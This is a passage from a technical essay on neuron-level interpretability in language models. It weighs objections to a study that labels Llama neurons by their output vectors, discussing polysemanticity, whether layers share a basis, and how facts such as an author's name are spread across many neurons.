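The phrase "at once" also narrows the claim. A neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, but never both at the same time. Such a neuron would not contradict the finding, although it needs two labels. This seems fair to me, because anyone using the labels can check the sign on any token.

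Another difficulty is that the J-lens gives no readable list for some vectors. If it gave a readable list for 60% of cases, and 1% of those were mixed, then 0.6% of all cases would be known to be mixed. The true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%, depending on the unreadable cases. These numbers are invented, but the unreadable share is unlikely to be negligible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the representations that the lens can read as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron that does some of that automatic processing might have one function, two functions, or a function for which there is no word.

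Noise in the lens could also make the count too high. Ayonrinde and Lindsey had to filter spurious tokens out of the lens's lists, and a spurious token next to a real one makes a single-concept neuron look mixed. Averaging can make the count too low, because it can hide a second concept that a neuron contributes only in rare contexts.

Finally, someone has to decide which inputs count as unrelated. Judges would disagree about the neuron that promotes Russian and Korean tokens. One would call it mixed because the languages are unrelated, while another would call it coarse because "text that isn't in English" is a reasonable concept, especially in a small model trained mostly on English. That decision alone could substantially change a count near 1%.

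### One name, two Johns

Calling "John" a single concept is a decision of this kind, because the evangelist and the password cracker share only a name. The neuron contributes to two concepts if concepts are things in the world, but only one if they are words.

I think the second reading is right for this neuron. It adds the same vector in both contexts, apart from its length, so the vector's direction contains no information about which John the text is about. If the model then writes "the Ripper" in one case and something about the Gospel in the other, the difference has to come from somewhere else. "Adds the name John" is therefore an accurate label, but it describes only a string of letters and doesn't explain how the model correctly identifies who wrote the fourth Gospel.

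The J-lens can't settle in general whether a neuron serves one concept or several, because it outputs tokens, and the number of tokens can differ from the number of concepts. For example, a neuron might promote "bat" both in passages about cricket and in passages about caves. Its token list would look as tidy as the "John" neuron's, yet most people would say that it serves two concepts. Another neuron might promote "water", "eau" and "agua", which are three tokens for one concept.

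How much this matters probably depends on the layer. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the model is mostly settling on the next token, so one would expect to find neurons that just promote a word. In the middle of the model, later layers still have to compute with whatever a neuron adds, so the difference between the word "bat" and the animal could change the result. A better test in those layers would be to add the neuron's output in a neutral context and see whether the model brings up facts about cricket or about caves.

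### Knowing the output but not the trigger

Even if every neuron had one clear output, an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would still want to know when each neuron fires, and couldn't learn that from the output.

One can predict from −w that the "John" neuron will make "John" more likely whenever it fires with a negative activation, but not that it will fire on a passage about password cracking. It may also fire before the names of kings or in lists of common first names, or other neurons may handle those. The only way to find out is to run the model on text, which brings back the old problem that the answer depends on the text. The second premise of the objection therefore still holds in one sense, because a neuron with unrelated triggers has no single condition for firing, even though it can have a single effect.

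That is fine for some purposes. An auditor looking for whatever could make a model write about bombs can reasonably start by searching output vectors for bomb-related tokens, and examine the triggers later. But the triggers matter most if the auditor wants an alarm that goes off when the input is about bombs, because each unrelated trigger causes false alarms.

To choose neurons for practical use, Shone and Dunlap look at the passages on which the neurons fire most strongly, the automated descriptions and the J-lens lists, rather than outputs alone. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is decent evidence that some neurons respond selectively enough to be useful, but not that the typical neuron does, because Shone and Dunlap picked the ones that looked suitable.

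The remaining worry is unfamiliar text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the original reasons for this research was to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. These situations are the most likely to be missing from the dataset used to describe a neuron. Output vectors help here because w is the same on familiar and unfamiliar text. An auditor can therefore know what a neuron will add when unfamiliar text activates it, though not always how that will affect later layers.

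### Would training produce mixed outputs?

There is a theoretical reason to expect more mixed outputs than Shone and Dunlap found. Bricken and colleagues first tried to get rid of polysemantic neurons by forcing fewer neurons to be active at a time, in some models only one. Allowing only one rules out superposition, because a single active neuron can't be part of a combination. The neurons were still polysemantic, which Bricken and colleagues explained with a very small example.

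Each text has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its predicted probabilities depend only on that neuron's state. Its loss is the cross-entropy that language models train on, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over texts.

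| The neuron fires on | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 1.39 |
| A only | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The neuron with one meaning predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and leaves three options open otherwise. The neuron with two meanings always leaves two options open, which is better on average. More generally, an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time.

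The advantage grows with the number of features. With n equally likely features and a neuron that fires on k of them, the loss is

(k/n) ln k + (1 − k/n) ln(n − k)

For n = 100, the loss is 4.61 without any neuron, 4.55 with a neuron that fires on one feature, and 3.91 with a neuron that fires on 50.

Unlike the "John" neuron, this neuron promotes both the token for A and the token for B when it fires on A and B, although only one of them can be right. Its inputs and output are both mixed, and Shone and Dunlap report that mixed outputs are rare. So either large models are not in the situation the example describes, or the count misses many neurons of this kind.

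Adding a second neuron to the example suggests one answer. If the first neuron fires on A and B and the second on A and C, together they identify the feature exactly, and the loss can fall to zero. If the first fires only on A and the second only on B, the model still can't distinguish C from D, and its loss is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the loss can also fall to zero, because D is the only feature that activates none of them. Mixing features in a neuron therefore lowers the loss when the model has too few neurons for the features it needs. A model with 512 neurons surely has too few, and one with 458,752 may have much less of a shortage, although it also has far more to represent.

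A shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because Cammarata trained image models over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. In the small models, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons covered specific kinds. The small models had too few neurons for each kind to have its own, but the inputs that shared a neuron were related.

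The four-feature example is compatible with this. Its loss is ln 2 whether the neuron pairs A with B, C or D, so the argument gives a reason for features to share a neuron but not for those features to be unrelated. If A and B are two kinds of car, a neuron that fires on both is probably easier to learn than one that fires on a car and a cat. I find this the most plausible way to reconcile the theory with a low rate of unrelated outputs, though the answer again depends on what counts as unrelated.

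### When neurons specialize

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) examines when training produces neurons that respond to one kind of input. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data. Each input belongs to one of 25 clusters, and some of its coordinates reveal which one. The network must predict a number that depends on one other coordinate, which is different for each cluster. It never receives the cluster labels.

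Shone and Dunlap counted a neuron as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely along one cluster's own directions, with a cosine of at least 0.9. For gated neurons, the gate's weights and the second factor's weights both had to meet this threshold for the same cluster. They counted a specialized neuron as monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy, the average squared activation, came from that cluster. A neuron that fired equally on all 25 clusters would get 4% of its energy from each. They repeated the experiment with 50 clusters whose directions overlap.

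| Neuron type | Specialized, 25 clusters (% of active neurons) | Monosemantic, 25 clusters (% of specialized) | Specialized, 50 clusters (% of active neurons) | Monosemantic, 50 clusters (% of specialized) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 15.7 | 65.7 | 22.2 | 99.5 |
| GELU (a smooth ReLU) | 77.7 | 45.7 | 74.6 | 65.4 |
| ReGLU (gated, with a ReLU gate) | 44.3 | 95.6 | 75.3 | 99.2 |
| SwiGLU (gated, as in Llama) | 57.7 | 71.8 | 39.9 | 68.9 |

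When Shone and Dunlap randomized the directions of the weights, almost no neurons passed the specialization test, so training must be responsible for the specialization. For SwiGLU, multiplying the two percentages shows that about 41% of active neurons are both specialized and monosemantic in the first experiment, and about 27% in the second. That is a large number of neurons, but still a minority. Specialized weights don't guarantee that a neuron is monosemantic, since more than a quarter of the specialized SwiGLU neurons got at least half of their energy from other clusters.

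Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that ReLU neurons specialize in a simplified version of this task if the weights start out very small. Early in training, the network's output is then close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each one turns towards whatever direction correlates best with the target. Only directions that belong to a single cluster are stable, not blends of several, so each neuron settles on one cluster at random. With enough neurons, every cluster is likely to get at least one. For 25 clusters, about 200 neurons give a 99% chance of this.

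This result and the ln 2 example need not conflict, because they concern different losses. Abedsoltan and colleagues used squared error, and Bricken and colleagues had already noted that squared error need not favour polysemantic neurons and may sometimes favour monosemantic ones. Language models train on cross-entropy, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The clustered networks also had plenty of neurons, with more than 160 for each of the 25 clusters.

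The study also concerns a different premise from the one Shone and Dunlap dispute. Its networks output a single number, so their neurons can't promote two unrelated tokens, and "monosemantic" refers only to the inputs on which a neuron fires. The "John" neuron, which has unrelated triggers and one output, would count as polysemantic by this measure. If language models behaved the same way as the study's networks, fewer neurons would have unrelated triggers.

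## The second objection: each layer represents concepts in its own way

A neuron with one clear output is still awkward to work with if that output would mean something different in every other layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses vectors of 4,096 entries at every depth, so it is possible to compute the angle between an output vector in layer 5 and one in layer 20. But the angle is informative only if a direction means the same thing at both depths. Otherwise, two neurons could have identical output vectors but different effects, or the same effect despite output vectors at right angles. To find all the neurons that promote "John", a researcher would then have to work out what directions mean separately for each of the 32 layers.

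Shone and Dunlap cite four studies for the observation that representations change from layer to layer. They reply that neurons still write in an "approximately fixed basis", in which a given direction in the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

### What changes between layers

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens for a model whose layers use different coordinates. Before the model's own matrix W_U scores the tokens, the lens replaces the stream h_ℓ with

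A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ

where training fits a separate matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer. The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens, which in some models often returned the token that the model had just read. Belrose and colleagues also took the translation for one layer and applied it in another. It worked almost as well in neighbouring layers and got worse with distance, so the change is gradual.

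This shows that layers differ, but not that they use different coordinates. A_ℓ may translate layer 5's representation of "boat" into the last layer's, but it is also trained to match the final prediction, so it has to predict what the later layers will add. If passages about fishing tend to end in "boat", the matrix for layer 5 will learn to turn "fishing" into "boat", even in a model where every layer represents "fishing" along the same direction.

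Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) allowed for changing directions in another way, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers together and reconstructs all of them:

h_ℓ ≈ f₁d₁,ℓ + f₂d₂,ℓ + f₃d₃,ℓ + …

The weight f₁ is the same in every layer, but feature 1 has a separate direction d₁,ℓ for each layer. A feature can therefore remain the same feature while its direction changes from layer to layer. Most of the features they found were strongest around one depth and faded in the layers on either side. The crosscoder's design allows the directions to differ between layers, so the method's success doesn't by itself show how much they need to differ.

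In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells and colleagues (2024) used ordinary sparse autoencoders, one for each layer of GPT-2, to look for features in adjacent layers that fire on the same tokens. Many features persisted from one layer to the next. Others behaved roughly like logical combinations of earlier features, for example by firing when two of them fired together, and some became more specialised. Because this method compares when features fire, it can follow a feature whose direction changes, but it doesn't measure the change.

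In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the opposite assumption to Lindsey's group. They trained a single autoencoder on the stream from every layer, so each feature had one direction for the whole model. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the stream carries its contents forward. Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could differ between tokens.

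The same direction was useful at several depths, which is what one would expect if layers share some of their coordinates, but the features didn't persist. Part of the reason may be that the autoencoder lets only a fixed number of features be active at a time, so an old feature can drop out when newer ones get stronger. Lawson and colleagues also repeated the analysis after passing each layer's stream through a ready-made tuned lens, to remove differences in coordinates, and got similar results. So at least some of the change between layers is in what the stream contains.

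More direct evidence for turning directions comes from an independent researcher's blog. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, followed 17 concepts, including negation, sentiment and deception, through 28 models. For each concept, Henry found the layer where the direction separating it from its opposite stops turning. In 304 of 442 pairs of a model and a concept, removing the concept at this layer did more damage than removing it at the layer where it was easiest to see. In GPT-2-XL, 59% of the separation for negation survived removal at the layer where it was easiest to see, and 31% survived removal at the layer where its direction stopped turning. The pattern was absent in Google's Gemma models, where removal at the later layer did more damage in only 44.1% of pairs. In the other models, the pattern could instead arise because removing a concept later leaves the model fewer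 layers in which to rebuild it.

If directions do turn, comparing them by angle should sometimes give the wrong answer, and *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines cases where it does. The usual shortcut for tracing a feature from one layer to the next is to compute the cosine between the two features' directions. The study compares this cosine with a measurement of how much the MLP changed each feature. It takes the stream after a layer, runs it through an autoencoder with and without what the MLP added, and computes the difference.

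The two can disagree even within one layer. Suppose a feature writes along (1, 0), but the autoencoder detects it with the vector (1, −1), which subtracts interference from a neighbouring feature. An MLP update of (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the feature's direction, yet it changes the detector's total by 1 − 1 = 0. An update of (0, −1) has a cosine of 0 and raises the total by 1. Anyone who compares neurons by the angles between their output vectors could be misled in the same way.

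### One concept can have several directions

A model can use different directions for the same concept at different depths even if a fixed vector has a similar effect wherever one adds it to the stream. These two properties are easy to confuse. Most of the evidence so far concerns the directions a model uses, whereas Shone and Dunlap's reply concerns the effect of a fixed vector.

In a simplified example, the stream has three entries, nothing is rescaled, and the row of W_U for "John" is (1, 1, 0). On passages about someone named John, a neuron in layer 5 adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and a neuron in layer 20 adds (0, 1, 0). If no later layer responds to these additions, each neuron raises the score of "John" by 1, even though their output vectors are at right angles. Each would have the same effect from any other layer.

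Suppose a researcher computes the "John" direction by subtracting the average stream on other passages from the average stream on passages about a John. After layer 5, the result is (1, 0, 0). After layer 20, it is (1, 1, 0), because the second neuron has added (0, 1, 0) and the earlier contribution is still in the sum. The direction has turned by 45°, although no layer has translated the earlier contribution.

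Because of this change in direction, a trained crosscoder would need two directions for its "John" feature, and a probe that learned (1, 1, 0) after layer 20 would give a weaker signal after layer 5. Neither result would count against the claim that each neuron's vector has a fixed meaning. Evidence against that claim would be a vector that promotes "John" when added at one depth and something else, or nothing, when added at another.

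### Why a shared stream makes fixed meanings plausible

*Weight Patching* (2026) describes the residual stream as a common coordinate system, because every attention head and MLP neuron adds its result to the same running total. This is true of the architecture, but whether a direction has the same meaning across layers depends on what later layers do with it.

Suppose someone adds a vector v after layer ℓ of a model with L layers. The final vector then changes by

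v + r_ℓ₊₁ + r_ℓ₊₂ + … + r_L

where r_k is the change in what layer k adds, now that its input is different. The first term is v itself, and it is the same whatever the value of ℓ. If someone adds v at a later layer m instead, the terms from r_ℓ₊₁ to r_m disappear, and the remaining ones may change somewhat because their inputs no longer include those earlier responses. So the effect depends on depth only through the responses.

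In a network without the running total, each layer passes on only its own output. One could rotate everything that layer 5 produces, correct for the rotation in the weights of layer 6, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so nothing in such a network favours keeping the same coordinates from one layer to the next. With a running total, a layer could change coordinates only by subtracting what earlier layers wrote and writing it again along new directions. Training can produce this, but it would use some of the layer's capacity.

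A common format across layers also lets a model write an intermediate result once for many later processes to read, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. If layer 5 detects that a passage is about spiders, layers 10, 15 and 20 can all use this without each having to learn a new code for "spider".

None of this guarantees a fixed meaning. Small responses can add up over many layers, and they add up faster if they point the same way. Suppose that each of 25 layers responds to v with a vector one fifth as long as v and at right angles to it. If the responses point in unrelated directions, their sum is about √25 × 0.2 = 1 times as long as v, and the total change has a cosine of about 0.71 with v. If they all point the same way, their sum is five times as long as v, and the cosine falls to about 0.20. In the second case, most of the effect would come from the layers' responses to v rather than from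 v itself.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap test their claim by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Each neuron still computes its activation a from the stream in its own layer, but the vector a·w is added to the stream at a different layer. The vector can be moved to a later layer in a single run of the model, by withholding it at its usual place and adding it further on. Moving it to an earlier layer takes two runs, because the model reaches that layer before it has computed a. They then compare the vector's effect on the output from its new position with its effect from the original one.

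The "John" neuron would be a demanding case. It writes in layer 28 of 32, so few layers process its output. If the same vector were written at layer 10, it would pass through an additional 18 layers, each of which could amplify it, cancel it or process it as something else. If the model still became more likely to output "John", those layers must leave the vector largely unchanged or respond to it in ways that also favour "John".

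Shone and Dunlap found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can label neurons without this consistency, because the J-lens has a separate matrix for each layer. It can turn an output vector from layer 5 and one from layer 20 into two lists of tokens, which are comparable even if the layers share no coordinates. Researchers do need a fixed basis to compare the raw vectors, search all layers for neurons that write in a given direction, or use a neuron's vector to steer the model from a different layer.

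The finding is harder to interpret because addition alone guarantees some agreement between layers. A random vector added at layer 5 also stays in the sum until the end. If later layers ignored it, it would have exactly the same effect as if it had been added at layer 20, although it would affect a jumble of unrelated tokens. Random vectors of the same length are therefore the natural control. If neurons' outputs keep their effects across layers better than random vectors do, training has probably produced a code that the layers share. If both keep their effects equally well, the fixed basis is mostly a consequence of addition.

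The second outcome is a serious possibility. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude models, the next layer's MLP responded to neurons' output vectors about as weakly as to random directions. This suggests that much of what neurons write travels towards the output with little processing. Vectors that later layers barely process are the easiest to move, but being able to move them would be weaker evidence that the layers represent concepts in the same way. The measurement covers only the next layer's MLP, though, and attention blocks also read the stream.

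The strength of a vector's effect can change with depth even if its meaning does not. Each block rescales the stream before reading it, and the stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. If its length is 10 after layer 5 and 50 after layer 20, a vector of length 1 is a tenth as long as the stream layer 6 reads but only a fiftieth as long as the one layer 21 reads. A test that compares only which tokens' scores rise would miss this, and a steering vector that works well in one layer may need a different multiplier in another.

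### If the basis is fixed, why does the logit lens fail?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the logit lens gives uninterpretable readouts in earlier layers because it assumes the same coordinates in all layers, and the J-lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. So Shone and Dunlap read their neurons with a tool that its inventors designed for a changing basis, but they report that the basis is approximately fixed.

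The conflict would be real if the basis were exactly fixed up to the last layer. No layers follow the last one, so its J-lens matrix is the identity and the lens reads w directly. If meanings were exactly fixed, J_ℓ w would have to point in the same direction as w for every neuron in every earlier layer too. But each layer has 14,336 neurons, and the stream has only 4,096 entries. A matrix can stretch 4,096 independent vectors by different factors without turning any of them, but if one more vector is a mixture of all the others, the matrix will turn it unless all the factors are equal. Barring special alignments among the neurons, J_ℓ would therefore have to be a multiple of the identity. The rescaling in the readout removes the multiple, so the logit lens and the J-lens would give the same list at every layer.

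The J-lens did better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Some of the logit lens's trouble in early layers may arise because the model hasn't yet worked out the answer. But the J-lens couldn't show a missing answer either, so the difference between the two lenses must come from what the later layers do. The qualifiers "approximately" and "most layers" must therefore allow for some real change. They could do so in at least three ways.

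The early layers may not share the common basis. In the Claude models, J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Even if that third lay outside the basis, the claim about most layers could still be true.

The change could also happen near the end. Suppose the stream has two entries, and in W_U "car" lies along the first and "John" along the second. Layers 10 to 27 leave the vector (1, 0) unchanged, and layer 28 swaps the two entries.

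| Where one adds (1, 0) | Logit lens reads | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After layer 10 | "car" | "John" |
| After layer 20 | "car" | "John" |
| After layer 27 | "car" | "John" |
| After layer 28 | "car" | "car" |

The vector keeps the same meaning across 18 layers, so the basis is fixed there, yet the logit lens is wrong in all of them. The J-lens is right because it includes the swap. Some evidence from the Claude models supports a late change of this sort. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked highly in the J-lens, and the predicted next token replaced them only in the last few layers. But this is a change in what the stream contains, which can happen without a change of coordinates.

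The basis could also drift slowly. Suppose the meaning of a direction turns by 3° per layer, always in the same plane. The table gives the cosine between a vector's effects at two depths.

| Layers apart | Angle | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 20 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 31 | 93° | −0.05 |

Over all pairs of layers in a 32-layer model, the average cosine is 0.78. From that average, one could fairly describe the meaning as roughly constant, even though a vector's effect in the first layer would be unrelated to its effect in the last. It therefore matters a great deal how far one moves an output. Moving it by five layers would hardly test the objection, since Belrose and colleagues had already found that neighbouring layers are similar.

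A vector can also change a good deal and keep roughly the same meaning, because a reader judges its meaning from its top few tokens, and "John" can stay at the top of the list while the rest of the vector changes. If layers add a response that is twice as long as the original vector, at right angles to it and unrelated to any particular word, the cosine between the old and new effects is only 0.45, but the list could still begin with "John". "Roughly the same meaning" is in this respect a weaker claim than "roughly the same vector", though it is probably the one that matters for labelling neurons.

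### Maps of how the J-lens changes

Measurements on open models give some idea of where the changes happen. In *J-space, open models*, Elie compared J-lens directions between every pair of layers in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. An AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote the article. Elie helped choose the questions, reviewed the results and has published the data. The agent's role and Elie's stated lack of expertise in the field are reasons for caution about the interpretation, but less so about the calculation, which is standard and easy to repeat.

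For each layer, the method takes 4,096 common tokens and finds the direction in the stream that makes each token more likely. It then builds a table K of the dot products between all pairs of these directions, after centring them. The similarity between layers A and B is the cosine between their two tables, treating each table as one long list of numbers:

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 if the directions have the same geometry in both layers. Two separate estimates of the lens for the same model score about 0.997, and two different models at the same relative depth score between roughly 0.5 and 0.7.

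By this measure, the layers of Qwen3-1.7B fall into three blocks: one near the input, a long one in the middle and a small one near the output. This counts against a single basis shared by all layers, because layers with the same basis would have the same directions for every token and score close to 1. It fits well with a basis that stays much the same through a long middle stretch and changes at either end, which would also explain why the logit lens fails there.

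But a high score within the middle block doesn't establish that the basis is fixed, because CKA ignores rotation. Suppose "John" lies along (1, 0) and "car" along (0, 1) in one layer, and both are rotated by 90° in the next, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two vectors keep their lengths and stay at right angles, so the tables are identical and CKA is 1. Yet a neuron's output vector of (1, 0) would have different effects in the two layers. It would raise "John" by 1 in the first, but in the next it would lower "car" by 1 and leave "John" unchanged.

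This matters in practice, at least between models. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's internal state at the word "France" and put it into a second model, replacing that model's state at "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They first fitted a rotation and a single scaling factor on fewer than 5,000 other facts. With this rotation and scaling, the second model gave the answer that matched the inserted state, such as "Paris", in a median of 41% of swaps across 20 pairs of models. With random or shuffled rotations, the best result for any pair was 2.2%. Two models can thus have similar geometry, yet swapping states between them rarely works without the right rotation.

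Cheng and colleagues compared models, not layers, so their results don't measure how far the layers of one model rotate. Their baseline for the 41% is still useful here. When they swapped in the second model's own state for "France", it gave the matching answer in a median of only 55% of cases. An intervention can fail often even without any difference in coordinates, so we should compare the effect of a neuron output moved to another layer with its effect in its own layer, not with perfect success.

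Moving a vector from one layer to another without rotating it works only if the two layers share coordinates for that vector, so Shone and Dunlap's experiment can answer the question that CKA leaves open. Together, the results suggest that most neurons write in a common basis over a long middle part of the model, with more change at the two ends. This is a guess, since the map comes from a small Qwen model and its blocks may not have the same boundaries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

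Depth also affects how far into the text a neuron's output reaches. Elie's agent made small changes to the stream in six models and measured the effect on the same token and on later ones. At most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token, and for changes in the deepest layers only 3 to 6% did. This makes sense because only attention carries information between tokens, and a change near the end has few attention blocks left to carry it. In every model there was a sharp drop at about 60 to 70% of the depth, or around layers 19 to 22 in a 32-layer model. If someone moves a neuron's output from layer 15 to layer 25, it may still promote the same word at the current token, but it loses most of its influence on the rest of the sentence.

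## The third objection: a fact is spread across many neurons

If directions keep roughly the same meaning through most of a model, a researcher can search every layer for the neurons that help produce a given answer. When the answer is a fact, such as who wrote a novel, the search usually finds many. Switching off a few neurons seldom makes a model lose a fact, so the model must spread the fact over many. The objection is that nobody can read a fact from single neurons if the model spreads it this way.

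Shone and Dunlap accept everything except that last step. In their tests, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Whether the last step holds depends on how the model spreads the fact. Suppose a model stores 16 authors in four neurons, each either on or off, and represents García Márquez with the pattern on, off, off, on. Each neuron is then on for eight authors who may have nothing in common, so a label for a single neuron would be useless. Suppose instead that one neuron pushes the answer towards people who write in Spanish, another towards Latin Americans and another towards novelists. The answer still depends on all of them, but a reader can tell what each one contributes.

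Ablation can help distinguish a code from a set of clues. Switching off one neuron of the code changes the answer from García Márquez to an arbitrary author, whereas switching off one clue should leave an answer that fits the remaining clues.

### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) made the most optimistic claim about where facts are, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. For each fact, they raised neurons' activations in steps from zero to their actual values and added up how strongly the probability of the right word responded at each step. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of several rewordings of the fact, to exclude neurons that respond to a particular phrasing. About four neurons per fact remained. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the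 right word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

A 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, and the right word may well still be the most likely. So these neurons influence the answer, but the result doesn't show that the fact is stored only in them.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic doubt in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* The same method also finds neurons for points of grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" fits the next noun, and few people would call those facts about the world. The researchers concluded that the neurons hold patterns for producing words, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

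### An attempt to follow the lookup

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain a whole lookup neuron by neuron. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts of the form "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes whose sport it could name. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the sport, because other athletes share each name, so the model has to combine the two before it can look up the sport. The researchers traced this work to five early MLP layers, at the last token of the name. By the end of those layers, the stream contained the sport in a form that a simple linear readout could recover, and later attention heads carried it to the end of the prompt.

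The five layers have about 51,000 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues could not work out how those neurons turn a name into a sport. One hypothesis was that individual neurons detect full names, for example by firing on "Jordan" only after "Michael", and then add stored facts about that person. The evidence went against the pure form of this hypothesis, partly because the later of the five layers built on what the earlier ones had added.

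They suggested that the failure occurred because no rule connects athletes' names with their sports, so a model can only memorise the pairs. A calculation has meaningful intermediate results, such as the spider in a question about the number of legs, but a table of unrelated pairs has none. If they are right, there may be no meaning to find in the middle of a lookup, whether a researcher studies neurons or other units.

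### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) had more success with a later stage of recall, in *Summing Up the Facts*. When a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) read from "Colosseum" and promote many things associated with it, including Italy and Rome, regardless of what the prompt asks. Other heads read from "country" and promote many countries, whichever building is named. Some heads use both words, and the MLPs also contribute. These contributions are often too weak or too unspecific to give the answer alone, but Italy gets the largest total because they overlap there.

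A modest overlap between what the heads promote can produce a confident answer. In an example with invented numbers, the "Colosseum" heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome, and the "country" heads add 2 to Italy, France and Egypt. Italy gets 4 and the other three get 2 each. Softmax then gives Italy 71% of the probability among the four, although it received only 40% of the total score.

Shone and Dunlap cite this study as a source of the third objection, since it found that recall depends on many components. But the study undermines the objection's last step, because most of those components have a short description, such as "promotes countries".

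Individual neurons can also have roles that we can describe. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces circuits through single MLP neurons. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", they found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the city's state, and they could change the answer by steering those neurons. But this is an easier case than a bare lookup, according to Nanda and colleagues' argument, because the model derives the answer in two steps.

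### How many neurons a fact takes

Shone and Dunlap title their result "Facts are recalled through several interpretable paths". According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, they tested 18 facts, and removing 15 of them required changing between 44 and 273 neurons each. The probability of the answer's first token fell gradually as they removed more of the related neurons, so generally no single neuron was decisive.

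These numbers are large compared with Dai and colleagues' four neurons, but the results are compatible because Dai and colleagues counted neurons that noticeably lower the probability of an answer, while Shone and Dunlap counted how many it takes to lose the answer. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even 273 neurons would be only 0.06% of the neurons.

They are also few compared with the neurons that a model needs for ordinary prediction. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts)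 models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

The 2.9% limit comes from the ablation by Tigges and colleagues. inneratom-ai points out that they left one always-active part of their Qwen model untouched, and that including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

Breaking one answer is much easier than preserving every prediction, because it only requires removing the neurons that put that answer ahead of its rivals. Preserving the predictions also requires keeping the neurons for grammar, topic and format. The two findings, a few hundred neurons for a fact and tens of thousands for a token, are therefore consistent. The rise with model size leaves open whether larger models also spread each fact more widely.

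### From *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Borges

One of the facts is that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. 新智元 reports that when Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in recalling it, the model named Jorge Luis Borges. That answer is wrong, but Borges is also a famous Latin American author, so he fits much of the information still available to the model.

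The earlier studies suggest how a model could answer the question correctly. Early layers combine the tokens of the title, since "solitude" alone could belong to many books. MLP neurons then add what the model associates with this title, such as Latin America, the Spanish language and the author's name. The word "author" in the question leads other components to promote writers. Attention brings these contributions to the last token, where more neurons can add to them, and the final matrix turns the sum into scores.

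The table gives invented scores for four candidates, with the neurons grouped by what they promote.

| Neurons that promote | García Márquez | Borges | Cervantes | Tolstoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous authors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| People who write in Spanish | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin American literature | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The author of this novel | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

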